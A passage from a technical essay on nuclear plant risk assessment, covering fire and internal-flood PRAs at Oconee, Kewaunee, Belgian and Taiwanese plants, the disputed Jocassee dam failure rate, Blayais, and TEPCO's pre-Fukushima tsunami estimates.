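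Experiments also showed that the models had underestimated some effects. Cable-burning tests by EPRI and the Nuclear Energy Institute in 2001 produced spurious operations far more readily than many engineers had expected. Later tests involved high-energy arcing faults, which are violent electrical discharges inside switchgear. Some of the equipment contained aluminium parts, and in some tests the damage extended further than the 2005 method assumed. The NRC warned operators about this in 2017. In 2023 the NRC and EPRI published a new method, NUREG-2262, in which the damage distance depends on the energy of the fault.

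No American reactor has melted down because of a fire, but that record is weak evidence in this argument, as a clean record was for unlisted scenarios. American plants have run for more than 4,000 reactor-years, and the chance of no such accident in 4,000 reactor-years would be about 82% at a fire CDF of 5 × 10⁻⁵ a year and 98% at a tenth of that frequency.

Near misses are more informative. In 1975 Rasmussen's team based its estimate on one fire, at Browns Ferry, in 200 reactor-years. If that is still the only American fire of its kind, the frequency is now below one in 4,000 reactor-years. With the team's figure of 0.003 for the chance that such a fire leads to a core melt, the estimated risk falls from about 10⁻⁵ to less than 10⁻⁶ per reactor-year. Some of that drop presumably comes from better seals, barriers and firefighting. Some of it arises because an estimate made just after the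 first bad fire tends to be too high. The 0.003 is still the weak point of the estimate, for the reasons given earlier.

The industry is probably right that many fire PRAs overestimate risk, particularly where analysts have filled gaps in cable tracing with cautious assumptions. But dividing every result by the same factor would be a mistake, because the same study can overestimate the risk in a room with untraced cables and underestimate it in the room next door, where analysts missed a possible arcing fault or spurious signal.

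## Internal flooding at Oconee and Kewaunee

Water from a broken pipe can disable several safety systems at once, as the cable fire at Browns Ferry did. The 1984 PRA of Unit 3 at the Oconee nuclear plant in South Carolina was one of the first to identify floods that start inside the plant as a potentially large part of the risk, according to Van Opstal, Golovchuk and Claus, in *Internal Flooding Level 1 PSA in Belgium*. (PSA, for probabilistic safety assessment, is the usual European name for PRA.)

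EPRI's Nuclear Safety Analysis Center and the plant's owner, Duke Power, wrote the Oconee study. Brookhaven National Laboratory reviewed it for the NRC. In *A Review of the Oconee-3 Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Hanan, Ilberg and colleagues (1986) repeated the flood analysis step by step. They changed many details but reached almost the same total for the main floods.

### A basement below the lake

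Oconee's three reactors share a turbine building. Steam from the turbines passes through condensers, where water from Lake Keowee cools it. The plant stands about 25 feet (7.6 metres) below the lake's surface. Lake water reaches the condensers through pipes 78 inches (two metres) across and returns to the lake on the other side of the plant. The pumps only have to overcome friction, so if a pipe broke, water would keep pouring into the building at nearly the normal rate even after the operators switched them off.

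The condenser circuit helps generate electricity, but it runs through the turbine basement, which also contains the feedwater and service water pumps. The main and emergency feedwater pumps supply the steam generators, which remove heat from the reactor, and the service water pumps cool other safety equipment. The pumps that inject water into the reactor are lower still, in the auxiliary building next door. Duke modified the doors between the two buildings to be watertight up to six feet, and the analysts assumed that any higher water would spill through quickly.

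Oconee had already flooded once, in 1976. The manways (access hatches) on the condenser's water boxes were open when an inverter, part of the electrical supply, failed. A valve holding back the lake then opened. Repairing the inverter and closing the valve took 45 minutes. By then the water was two feet deep, and equipment in both the main and emergency feedwater systems had failed.

No pipe broke in the 1976 flood, so a list of flood sources based only on pipe breaks would have missed it. The Oconee analysts reviewed about 60 floods at American nuclear plants up to 1981, mainly to learn how floods start. As a result, they added several causes to their list, including valves that open when they lose air pressure and pumps that burst on starting up. Only four of these floods exceeded 12,000 gallons (45 cubic metres) a minute.

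### How fast the water rises

The analysts kept a flood source on their list if it could both shut the reactor down and disable equipment needed to cool the core. A few thousand gallons a minute is enough for a shutdown, because operators must trip the reactor by hand when water half a foot deep sets off an alarm. Damaging the cooling equipment takes at least 12,000 gallons a minute, because a large drain in the basement wall carries smaller flows away.

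During a walkdown, Brookhaven's reviewers checked the height of the important equipment. The next table gives the water depths at which the equipment fails and the time the water takes to reach those depths, allowing for the drain.

| Depth | What fails | At 75,000 gallons a minute | At 170,000 | At 450,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 feet | Some pumps in the steam cycle; the flood alarm sounds | 5 minutes | 2.6 minutes | 1 minute |
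| 2 feet | Main and emergency feedwater pumps, air compressors | 30 minutes | 11 minutes | 4 minutes |
| 4 feet | Service water pumps | 90 minutes | 24 minutes | 8.5 minutes |
| 6 feet | Water enters the auxiliary building, where the injection pumps fail | Never | 45 minutes | 13.5 minutes |

A complete break of a 78-inch pipe would release about 450,000 gallons a minute. Most floods would be much smaller. For pipes and valves, the Oconee analysts assumed that one rupture in ten would be the largest possible size, three in ten would be large, and six in ten would be medium.

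Expansion joints, the flexible sections that let the pipes move, account for about a third of all the floods in the model. The analysts estimated that each joint would burst at random about once in 4,000 years. A joint can also burst when a nearby valve slams shut and sends a pressure surge through the pipe, as happened at the Quad Cities plant in 1972 and at La Crosse in 1985. The Oconee building has 18 valves that could do this. The analysts put the rate at which each closes by mistake at 8.9 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, and judged that three closures in ten would cause a severe rupture:

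18 × 8.9 × 10⁻⁸ × 8,760 hours × 0.3 ≈ 4.2 × 10⁻³ a year.

With the random failures, the total for expansion joints was about 10⁻² a year.

Maintenance is the other main source of flooding. The circuit has about 100 manways, and the analysts estimated the chance of closing one incorrectly at 3 in 1,000. They assumed that staff would correct nine out of ten such mistakes on the inlet side of the condenser. Brookhaven removed this assumption because it saw no good reason to treat the inlet more favourably than the outlet.

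The study's estimates add up to 0.029 floods a year and Brookhaven's to 0.034, or about one flood every 30 years. American plants had three turbine-building floods above 12,000 gallons a minute in about 436 building-years, or 0.007 a year for an average building. Oconee's turbine building houses the piping of three units, so multiplying by three gives roughly 0.02 a year, which is reasonably close to both estimates given that it is based on only three floods.

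### Stopping the water

After the alarm, the operators are supposed to switch off all the pumps in the condenser circuit. Valves on the lake side and at the condenser outlets then close automatically within about three minutes. Up to 20,000 gallons a minute can still flow back from the lake through a smaller cooling system. Duke's engineers designed it that way to keep the service water pumps supplied.

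This can fail if the operators act too late, a relay fails or a valve sticks. Brookhaven noticed that the study gave two failure probabilities for motor-driven valves in the condenser circuit, 0.0064 in the flood analysis and 0.1 in a table of plant data. If the valves fail independently, the chance that at least one of the four intake valves sticks open is about 2.5% with the lower figure and 34% with the higher. Duke explained that the higher figure came from valves on an emergency discharge line, which play no part in stopping a flood, and Brookhaven accepted the explanation.

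Operators cannot stop some floods by closing a valve, because the valve itself has burst or because the water is coming from one of the few manways that no valve can isolate. In the worst cases they would have to lower the water level in Lake Keowee.

### From flood to core damage

A flood of 170,000 gallons a minute submerges the feedwater pumps within 11 minutes. Pressure in the reactor's cooling system rises, and safety valves may have to open to relieve it. If one sticks open, the reactor loses water. The injection pumps could replace that water, but the flood reaches them within 45 minutes.

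Without the feedwater pumps, cooling through the steam generators depends on Oconee's Standby Shutdown Facility, a backup with its own pumps. It draws water from Unit 2's condenser piping, so shutting off water from the lake to stop a flood can also cut off the facility's supply. This is one reason core damage after about 12 hours or more makes up nearly half of Brookhaven's total.

Brookhaven sorted the floods into 14 categories and calculated a conditional core damage probability for each. The next table combines them into six.

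| Flow (gallons a minute) | Can the valves stop it? | Floods per year | Conditional core damage probability | CDF (per year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 170,000 or more | No | 1.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.19 | 3.6 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 170,000 or more | Yes | 3.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.013 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 60,000 to 170,000 | No | 4.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.021 | 9.6 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 60,000 to 170,000 | Yes | 1.2 × 10⁻² | 0.0008 | 9.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 12,000 to 60,000 | No | 2.7 × 10⁻³ | 0.004 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
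| 12,000 to 60,000 | Yes | 1.9 × 10⁻² | 0.0003 | 6.4 × 10⁻⁶ |

The rows add up to 7.8 × 10⁻⁵ a year; Brookhaven's summary gives 8.0 × 10⁻⁵ because of rounding. Floods that the valves cannot stop make up a tenth of all floods but nearly three quarters of the risk.

A single event, the complete rupture of one of the 18 condenser outlet valves, contributes 3.4 × 10⁻⁵ a year, more than two fifths of the total. Its frequency follows from the study's data. Each valve leaks at a rate of 2.0 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, one leak in 18 counts as a rupture, and one rupture in ten is of the largest size:

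18 valves × 2.0 × 10⁻⁷ × 8,760 hours × 1/18 × 0.1 ≈ 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ a year.

The ratio of one in 18 is the weak point here. The study based it on 18 reports of leaking valves, only one of which could be considered a rupture. Brookhaven had trouble reproducing the ratio, because it found 110 reports of external leaks or ruptures in the same source and none was a significant external rupture. It kept the ratio of one in 18 for lack of time. If the ratio were one in 110, the contribution from these valves would drop to about 5.6 × 10⁻⁶ a year.

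Other disputed numbers, such as the flow from a burst expansion joint, matter less. Duke calculated about 76,000 gallons a minute, Brookhaven's simpler equations gave 120,000, and the plant's own safety report gave 115,000. At the higher flows, the water could reach the auxiliary building. But with Brookhaven's conditional probabilities, moving these floods into the higher category adds only about 5 × 10⁻⁶ a year, because the valves can usually stop them in time.

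### What the Oconee total included

The table below compares the study's results with Brookhaven's. The figures for internal events come from the review's companion volume, in which Hanan and colleagues examined accidents that begin with equipment failures or a loss of outside power.

| Cause of core damage | Oconee study (per year) | Brookhaven (per year) |
|---|---|---|
| Internal events | 5.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 9.3 × 10⁻⁵ |
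| Main turbine-building floods | 8.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 8.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Other turbine-building floods | Not in final results | 4.8 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Auxiliary-building floods | Not in final results | 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Earthquakes | 6.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 8.2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Fires | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.9 × 10⁻⁶ to 2.2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Tornadoes | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| External floods, from failure of a dam upstream | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | Not reassessed |
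| Sum | 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.3 × 10⁻⁴ to 5.4 × 10⁻⁴ |

Brookhaven's sum includes the Oconee study's own figure for external floods. The main turbine-building floods are the largest item in the study, at about 35% of the total. A PRA limited to internal events would have put the plant's core damage frequency (CDF) at about a fifth of the total.

Brookhaven estimated 9.7 × 10⁻⁵ a year for all internal floods combined, with a 5th percentile of 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ and a 95th percentile of 2.8 × 10⁻⁴. Like the Reactor Safety Study's error band, this range does not cover causes missing from the model.

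The study analysed floods in the auxiliary building and the remaining floods in the turbine building but left both out of its final results. It estimated 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ a year for the auxiliary building. Adding Brookhaven's figure for the other turbine-building floods brings the omitted total to about 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ a year, or 7% of the study's total. That is slightly above the 5% limit that Drouin and colleagues later suggested for everything analysts leave out.

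The figure for the auxiliary building is only a rough upper limit. The analysts started from two floods in 375 building-years, judged that a fifth of such floods could threaten the injection pumps, and concluded that the resulting risk was below 15% of the total for internal floods. Brookhaven did not have enough detail to check this and used 15%, so the true value could be much lower. Even so, the analysts had an estimate and could have put it in the final table.

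The two teams agreed closely on the main floods, which is encouraging, but their estimates were not fully independent. Brookhaven recalculated the flow rates, rebuilt parts of the fault trees and reran the accident sequences, but mostly kept the study's data on pipes, valve ruptures and drainage. The review is therefore good evidence that the model was sound and the arithmetic correct, and weaker evidence that the inputs were correct. In a separate paper, *A Review of the Turbine-Building Flooding Study of the Oconee PRA*, Ilberg and Hanan identified the main error as one of classification. The study had counted about 20% of the flood risk as early core damage instead of late core damage, which did not change the total.

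For fires, Brookhaven's highest estimate was about 30 times its lowest. The Oconee team had studied floods in four rounds, the last of which took account of plant modifications, but had made only a rough analysis of fires. Brookhaven found several places where more detailed work would change the result. It also added an accident sequence in which a fire damages some control and power cables but not others. Duke replied that this was possible in theory but too improbable to include. Without that sequence, Brookhaven's range falls to between 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ and 8.1 × 10⁻⁵ a year, and the highest estimate is still about 30 times the lowest. The low fire figure of 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ was therefore much less certain than the flood figure.

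The companion volume describes another failure that spreads from an ordinary plant system. When Oconee loses its compressed air, a valve opens and drains the tank that supplies emergency feedwater. The study assumed that the operators had two to six hours to respond. At a meeting with Duke, the reviewers established that about one hour was more realistic. This raised the estimated risk of losing air from 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ to 3.1 × 10⁻⁵ a year and explained most of the difference between the two estimates for internal events. Duke closed another valve in the same line as a temporary fix.

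### Drains, door gaps and trenches at Kewaunee

Kewaunee, a single-reactor plant on Lake Michigan in Wisconsin, had run for about thirty years when NRC inspectors found that a flood in its turbine building could reach the equipment needed to shut the reactor down safely. Dominion, the plant's owner, estimated how much this mattered in *Safety Significance Evaluation of Kewaunee Power Station Turbine Building Internal Floods* (2005).

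Safeguards alley, a row of rooms beside the turbine building, held the auxiliary feedwater pumps, both emergency diesel generators, the safety switchboards and the panel for shutting the reactor down from outside the control room. The plant's design was supposed to protect all this equipment from a burst pipe or tank. The pipes in the turbine building were not in Class I, the plant's category for equipment with a safety function, so the inspectors had to consider that these pipes might break, at random or in an earthquake.

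The floor drains in most of the rooms led to a sump in the turbine building and had no check valves to stop water from flowing back. When the sump overfilled, water would come up through the drains, and the level in those rooms would closely follow the level in the turbine building. The diesel generator rooms did have check valves in their drains, but water could enter under the doors, and an open trench joined one of these rooms to a switchboard room. The drains could not empty the diesel generator rooms, because they led to the same flooded sump.

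Dominion measured the floors, modelled the rising water and tested electrical breakers in simulated floods. It found that a few inches of water could do serious damage:

| Depth | What fails |
|---|---|
| 4 inches (10 cm) | A 4,160-volt safety switchboard, and the second one once water in its own room is this deep |
| 9 inches | The oil pump needed to start the steam-driven auxiliary feedwater pump |
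| 11 inches | The second set of 480-volt safety switchboards |
| 13 inches | The motor-driven auxiliary feedwater pumps |
| 18 inches in the turbine building | The connections for outside power, after which Dominion assumed core damage |

Operators in the control room would probably first learn of a flood from a high-level sump alarm. Under the procedure, they would send someone to look. They would then have several chances to stop the flood before the next item failed, and the time available would depend on which pipe had broken.

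Dominion calculated that these flood routes had added 7.2 × 10⁻⁵ a year to the plant's CDF. The NRC rates problems Green, White, Yellow or Red, in order of increasing severity. Dominion rated this one Yellow, which covers increases between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴ a year. It considered its estimate cautious because, for example, it did not count on the operators switching off the fire pumps.

Half of the risk came from large breaks in an expansion joint on the condenser's inlet side. Breaks in feedwater and steam pipes contributed another 29%. Steam from such a break would set off the fire sprinklers, and the fire pumps would then flood the building. In a fire analysis, those sprinklers would normally be counted only as protection.

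Dominion's 7.2 × 10⁻⁵ is only the extra risk from the drains, gaps and trenches. A PRA that treated safeguards alley as watertight would have left out all of that risk, however good its data on pipe breaks. Drawings may show a door or a drain without showing the gap under the door or the missing check valve.

### The present method

Analysts now generally follow EPRI's *Guidelines for Performance of Internal Flooding Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2009), which divides the work into 11 tasks. *Internal Flooding Risk Assessment in the Pre-Defueled Phase of BWR/4 Mark I* (Lin, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) applies the guidelines to a reactor in Taiwan that has stopped operating but still contains fuel.

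Analysts first split the plant into flood areas and list the water sources and important equipment in each. They check these lists on a walkdown, where they also measure the free floor space and look for drains, curbs and openings. They may then drop an area if it has no water source and no water can enter from elsewhere, or if a flood there would neither start an accident nor damage anything important. They keep an area with no important equipment in the analysis if its water could flow into an area that has such equipment.

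For the remaining areas, the analysts define scenarios by flow rate. Lin and colleagues call anything below 100 gallons a minute a spray and anything above 2,000 a major flood. For each scenario, the analysts estimate how often it happens, which equipment it disables and whether the operators can stop it in time. They then calculate core damage as they do for fires. Finally, they document the analysis.

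The usual formula for the frequency of a pipe flood is

f = L × λ × P,

where L is the length of pipe in the area, λ the yearly failure rate per foot and P the probability that a failure is a rupture. "Failure" here includes any defect that needs repair, such as a pinhole leak or a thinning wall. EPRI publishes the rates and has revised them several times.

In the invented two-pump plant, suppose that 200 feet of the washroom pipe run through the pump area, that such pipe fails once per 100,000 foot-years, and that one failure in twenty is a rupture. The flood frequency is then

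200 × 10⁻⁵ × 0.05 = 10⁻⁴ a year,

the value used earlier. The earlier result of 10⁻⁷ a year for this flood with the pumps in separate rooms assumed that no water crosses between them. Suppose instead that water runs under the door and reaches the other pump after 90 minutes, and that in one flood in a hundred the operators have not closed the right valve by then. The gap under the door adds 10⁻⁴ × 0.01 = 10⁻⁶ a year, ten times the earlier contribution. If the rooms have no flood alarm and nobody visits them in time, the contribution goes back up to 10⁻⁴, and the owner has gained nothing by separating the pumps.

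At the Taiwanese plant, a large fire-water pipe in one switchgear room could burst and flood both that room and the one next door, cutting off all four main power supplies that keep the fuel cool. Lin and colleagues set the conditional probability of uncovering the fuel at 1. Their first, cautious estimate for the group of buildings containing these rooms was 5 × 10⁻⁷ a year. A detailed analysis of the switchgear flood, including the time the operators would have to shut off the water, gave 1.4 × 10⁻⁸. They suggested keeping a valve upstream of the pipe closed except when someone needs the water, which would remove the hazard.

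### Belgium and the NRC's Level 3 project

Belgium made internal-flood studies compulsory by the end of 2015, following a recommendation from western Europe's nuclear regulators. Van Opstal and colleagues, at the engineering company Tractebel, adapted the EPRI guidelines for five reactors at Doel and Tihange. They wrote software to calculate where water would flow from each area. In their model, an ordinary fire door collapses when the water against it is a metre deep, and the program then recalculates the route. Where data were missing, they began with cautious assumptions and collected more data only for the floods that dominated the result.

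For most of the units, internal floods contributed about 10⁻⁷ a year to the core damage frequency, compared with about 10⁻⁵ from internal events. The contribution from floods was highest at one of the oldest units, where all the pumps for an important cooling system are in the same flood area. Unlike the others, that unit has no emergency system to take over if those pumps fail.

The NRC (2022) also analyzed internal flooding in its Level 3 PRA project, which follows accidents at an unnamed American plant with two reactors through to their effects on the public. The flood volume describes the plant as it was in 2012. The NRC reused much of the operator's existing flood study, which had identified hundreds of flood areas and, after the first screening, 78 scenarios. NRC staff estimated the CDF of each scenario and kept those that made up the top 95% of the total, plus any other that contributed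 more than 1%, which left 23.

The NRC cautiously assumed that a flood disables everything in the room where it starts and in any room the water spreads to, and it gave the operators no credit for stopping a flood in any of the 23 scenarios. It also tested some of its assumptions about where the water goes. One test varied the probability that a flood in one part of the control building spreads. Another considered water reaching both 4,160-volt safety switchgear rooms, the same kind of link as in the Taiwanese plant.

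The NRC was less thorough in looking for unknown routes. Its staff visited the plant in June 2013 but inspected only selected areas, and the NRC noted that the inspection was not exhaustive. The staff chose areas mainly because the equipment there was important in the existing PRA, because the operator's flood study already ranked them highly, or because water might spread from one reactor unit to the other. They found nothing that contradicted the operator's study. Choosing areas this way was sensible for a short visit, but it was poorly suited to finding a missing check valve in a room that the operator's analysts had wrongly considered safe.

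### Why the results differ so much

Brookhaven's flood CDF for Oconee is nearly a thousand times that of most Belgian units. The frequency and size of floods must explain some of the gap, since few plants stand below a lake that can flow into the basement by itself, but they are unlikely to explain all of it. In Brookhaven's model, about one flood in 400 at Oconee led to core damage. If a Belgian unit had a tenth as many floods as Oconee, a CDF of 10⁻⁷ would mean that about one flood in 30,000 led to core damage.

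The layout of the Belgian plants makes such a low proportion plausible. Most of the units have a second set of safety systems that can take over if a flood disables the first. At Tihange, water from the turbine hall cannot reach the auxiliary feedwater pumps from inside the plant, so the hall contributes less than 4% of the flood risk despite its large pipes. At Doel, water generally has to fill larger rooms and sumps before it can spread from one set of safety equipment to the other. Oconee, by contrast, had its main and emergency feedwater pumps in the same basement, and even the backup facility took its water from the condenser circuit.

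Differences in scope also affect the comparison. The Belgian studies left out floods caused by earthquakes, which made up 9% of the risk at Kewaunee. They also excluded pipes in most standby systems. These omissions lower the Belgian figures, though probably by much less than a factor of a thousand, while cautious assumptions about doors and drains raise them.

The low figures also depend on barriers that people can open. At Doel, watertight doors protect the auxiliary feedwater pumps from a flood in the turbine hall. The study showed how important it was to keep these doors closed. They are now locked, so nobody can open them without permission from the control room.

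## External floods, shared sites and Fukushima Daiichi

The floods in the Oconee and Kewaunee studies start in a plant's own pipes. A flood from a river, a reservoir or the sea can also cut off outside power, block the roads and reach every reactor on a site at once. A storm flood at Blayais in France and a dispute over how often a dam above Oconee might fail were both warnings of this before the 2011 accident at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan.

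### The storm at Blayais, 1999

Blayais has four pressurised water reactors on the Gironde estuary. Its designers set the ground level at 4.5 metres above the French height datum, half a metre above the level they considered safe from flooding, and put some equipment in basements. The sea wall was 5.2 metres high facing the estuary and 4.75 metres high along the sides.

On the evening of 27 December 1999, a storm drove the incoming tide up the estuary, and the water reached between 5.0 and 5.3 metres. All four reactors lost their 225-kilovolt power supply. Units 2 and 4 also lost their 400-kilovolt supply and ran on diesel generators until about 10.20 pm. At Unit 1, water disabled one of the two pairs of pumps that cool the safety equipment. In Units 1 and 2, it also disabled the low-pressure injection pumps and the pumps that spray water into the containment. The fuel in the reactors was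 unharmed.

French rules at the time required analysts to consider river floods, dam failures, tides, storm surges and tsunamis. They did not mention wind-driven waves on rivers, although an official report on a 1981 flood had described such waves on the same flood plain. The owner, Électricité de France (EDF), also knew that the wall was too low. Its 1998 safety review called for a height of 5.7 metres, but EDF postponed the work from 2000 to 2002. Four weeks before the storm, the regional authority wrote to ask why.

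EDF later raised the wall to 8 metres and sealed openings into the buildings. French analysts added eight causes of flooding, including wind waves, heavy rain and rising groundwater, to the original five. They now also consider realistic combinations of these causes.

### The dam above Oconee

Lake Jocassee lies about 12 miles (19 km) upstream of Oconee, behind a rockfill dam 385 feet (117 metres) high. The 1984 PRA put the frequency of core damage from external floods at 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ a year. According to Hanan and colleagues, this came entirely from random failure of the dam, which the study assumed would always lead to core damage. A random or "sunny day" failure happens without an earthquake or extreme rainfall, for example when water erodes the inside of the dam.

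The analysts had based the failure rate on records of similar dams. *NRC Relicensing Crisis at Oconee Nuclear Station* (Mitman, 2021) gives their median estimates as 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ a year for the period since 1900, 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ since 1940 and 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ since 1960. Jeffrey Mitman had worked on the dam as an NRC risk analyst and wrote this history for two environmental groups that opposed extending Oconee's licences.

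Oconee's Standby Shutdown Facility, the backup for cooling all three reactors, had a five-foot flood wall. Workers removed a 6-by-10-inch cover plate to run cables through the wall and left it off for about two years. The NRC rated this violation White, and Duke appealed the rating twice. The second appeal, in 2007, led NRC staff to recheck the estimate of how often the dam was likely to fail.

Lochbaum (2014), in *Oconee Irony*, gives the critics' account of what they found. Duke had taken three failures of dams like Jocassee and divided them by the operating years of dams of all kinds:

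3 / 220,080 dam-years ≈ 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ a year.

When the NRC used matching groups of dams, the rate rose to 1.92 × 10⁻⁴ a year, about 14 times as high.

NRC documents support this account of the error. According to the slides in NRC's *Oconee Nuclear Station Standby Shutdown Facility (SSF) Flood Barrier Breach Violation*, Duke included the operating years of other dam types but not their failures. A draft memo by Cunningham, Hiland and Gitter, in *Oconee Flood Protection and the Jocassee Dam Hazard Basis*, makes the same criticism and reports that American dams over 50 feet high had 69 failures in 213,074 dam-years, or 3.2 × 10⁻⁴ a year. That number of dam-years is close to Lochbaum's, so three failures is far too few for a group that large.

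The exact figure of 1.92 × 10⁻⁴ is less certain, because Mitman gives 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ for the same NRC decision. The next table shows how the estimates changed.

| Estimate | Basis | Failures per dam-year |
|---|---|---|
| Oconee PRA, 1984 | Similar dams since 1960, random failures only | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ (median) |
| Duke, 1995 | Update of the PRA | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| NRC, 2007 | Matching groups of dams | 1.92 × 10⁻⁴ (Lochbaum) or 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ (Mitman) |
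| Cunningham and colleagues | 4 failures in 19,900 dam-years, adjusted with data on other large dams | 2.1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| NRC, 2010 | 6 failures in 21,490 dam-years | 2.8 × 10⁻⁴ |

The last estimate comes from Vail, Ferrante and Mitman (2010), in *Generic Failure Rate Evaluation for Jocassee Dam*. They began with 13 failures of rockfill and partly rockfill dams, and removed those that happened during construction or within a few years of it. They then used Bayes' theorem to combine the remaining six with the record of all large American dams, which carried about as much weight as 0.83 failures in 2,589 dam-years:

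(0.83 + 6) / (2,589 + 21,490) ≈ 2.8 × 10⁻⁴ a year.

The 5th percentile is 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ and the 95th is 4.8 × 10⁻⁴. Laur (2010), who peer-reviewed a draft of this calculation, told the team in *DRA/APOB's documentation of the generic dam failure frequency* that he got about half their frequency. Eleven days later, Mitman (2010) reported in *Generic Failure Rate Evaluation for Jocassee* that the team had dealt with all of Laur's comments.

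Duke objected that a random failure of Jocassee was not credible, given the dam's design, construction and regular inspections. The objection has some merit. The four most recent failures in the NRC's sample involved dams between 54 and 105 feet high, and one held back mining waste. Vail and colleagues could not tell whether Jocassee was better built than average, because the databases do not record quality.

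The NRC was also inconsistent about which failures were random. Its *Oconee Flood Issue Jocassee Dam Failure Frequency* bases a random failure rate on two dams, Frenchman in Montana and Skagway in Colorado. Vail and colleagues list both as failures caused by floods, and excluded Frenchman because it failed a year after completion. Even with fewer failures counted, the 2010 rate exceeds the PRA's original estimate. It is 2.3 × 10⁻⁴ a year without Skagway and 9.3 × 10⁻⁵ with only two of the six failures, which is still at least four times the PRA's medians.

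### What the wrong rate did to the results

The estimated flood height was also wrong. A study in the early 1980s predicted 4.71 feet of water around the Standby Shutdown Facility, so Duke's five-foot wall seemed sufficient. In 1992, another study that Duke prepared for the federal agency that licenses dams predicted between 12.5 and 16.8 feet. The NRC later asked for the original calculation, but it was no longer available, according to NRC's *Oconee Flood Protection*.

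Duke continued to use the low dam failure rate. Its 1998 application to renew Oconee's licences included the following estimates, which Mitman reproduces:

| Hazard | CDF (per year) |
|---|---|
| Internal events | 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Earthquakes | 3.9 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Tornadoes | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ |
| External floods | 5.9 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Fires | 4.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Total | 8.9 × 10⁻⁵ |

External floods make up 7% of this total. If Duke used its 1995 dam failure rate of 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ a year, it assumed that about 45% of dam failures would lead to core damage. With the rate of 1.92 × 10⁻⁴ a year and the same 45%, floods contribute 8.7 × 10⁻⁵ and the total nearly doubles, to 1.7 × 10⁻⁴. If the water always overtops the wall, as the 1992 study implies, floods contribute 1.92 × 10⁻⁴, or 70% of a total of 2.8 × 10⁻⁴.

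The low rate also affected Duke's 1998 decision not to raise the wall to ten feet. Duke concluded that the benefit would not justify the cost, and the NRC agreed. Using the later dam failure rate would have made the calculated benefit many times larger, although a ten-foot wall would still have been too low for the flood in the 1992 study.

NRC (2011) found that other operators had used the Oconee PRA's estimate of the dam failure rate, directly or indirectly, after an NRC report on external hazards cited the PRA in 1987. It also found that most plants' studies of external hazards had screened out dam failure. A later NRC review found that several documents simply described a dam failure as "not credible" or "highly unlikely". A draft warning to operators, circulated with Philip (2010), *Draft IN on Dam Failure Rates*, noted that the Oconee rate excluded earthquakes and overtopping by floodwater,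 and so left out most of the ways in which dams have failed. It concluded that the historical record might not justify a general rate much below 10⁻⁴ a year. The NRC issued the warning in 2012.

ENR's *Duke Devising Contingency Shutdown Plan for Oconee Unit* reports that the NRC had already raised the concern in 1977, and that Duke had promised to address it in the 1990s before the matter was dropped.

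The NRC let Oconee keep running while Duke worked on a solution. Cunningham and colleagues gave several reasons: Duke inspected the dam every two weeks, drought had lowered the lake by 23 feet, and an accident would take days to develop into a large release. In 2010 the NRC made 15 protective measures mandatory, including a wall to divert floodwater and rocks to protect an embankment from erosion, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Disaster by Design/ Safety by Intent #48*.

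Whether Duke has done enough is still disputed. The NRC concluded in 2016 that the modifications would adequately protect the plant if the dam failed, according to World Nuclear News' *Oconee flood protection improvements complete*. Mitman replies that the NRC had required protection against 19.5 feet of water in January 2011, and that he found no record of Duke completing that protection. He thinks the later review applied a weaker standard.

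Within days after the Fukushima accident began, an NRC staff member wrote that a failure of Jocassee Dam would be as devastating for Oconee as the tsunami had been in Japan (*NRC Agrees Modifications to South Carolina Nuclear Plant Adequate If Dam Fails*, Occupational Health & Safety, 2016).

### The tsunami estimates for Fukushima Daiichi

The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) owned Fukushima Daiichi, a plant with six boiling water reactors on Japan's Pacific coast. The ground was 10 metres above sea level at Units 1 to 4 and 13 metres at Units 5 and 6, while the seawater pumps that cooled the plant stood at 4 metres.

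TEPCO's PRAs dealt mainly with equipment failures and operator errors inside each reactor, and had no accident sequences for a tsunami. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) also criticised them in *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident* (2015) for leaving out internal flooding and for being optimistic about what operators could do in an accident. TEPCO treated tsunamis as a design question instead. Its engineers chose the highest wave they considered credible and checked that the plant could withstand it. This method does not estimate how often a higher wave might come or what damage it would do.

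The highest credible wave changed several times:

| Year | Basis of the estimate | Height at the site |
|---|---|---|
| 1966 | The 1960 Chilean tsunami, as measured at a nearby port | 3.1 metres |
| 2002 | A new method from the Japan Society of Civil Engineers | 5.7 metres |
| 2008 | Trial calculation for a large earthquake off Fukushima | Up to 15.7 metres |
| 2008 | Model of the Jogan tsunami of the year 869 | About 9 metres |
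| 2009 | The 2002 method with newer data on the sea floor | 6.1 metres |

The trial calculation was based on a 2002 government forecast. Japan's Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion said that a tsunami-generating earthquake of about magnitude 8.2 could happen anywhere along the Japan Trench, the deep fault zone offshore. It put the chance in the next 30 years at about 20% for the whole trench and 6% for any particular stretch. TEPCO's engineers took a model of an 1896 earthquake further north, moved it to the sea off Fukushima and calculated a tsunami height of 15.7 metres at the southern end of the site.

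In July 2008 TEPCO's managers decided not to start building defences on the basis of this result. They asked the Society of Civil Engineers to study the question and kept the lower design height in the meantime. There was no record of such an earthquake off Fukushima, and the Headquarters had rated its confidence in the forecast as fairly low. A sea wall would have taken about four years and cost tens of billions of yen. TEPCO gave the regulator the 15.7-metre figure on 7 March 2011, four days before the accident.

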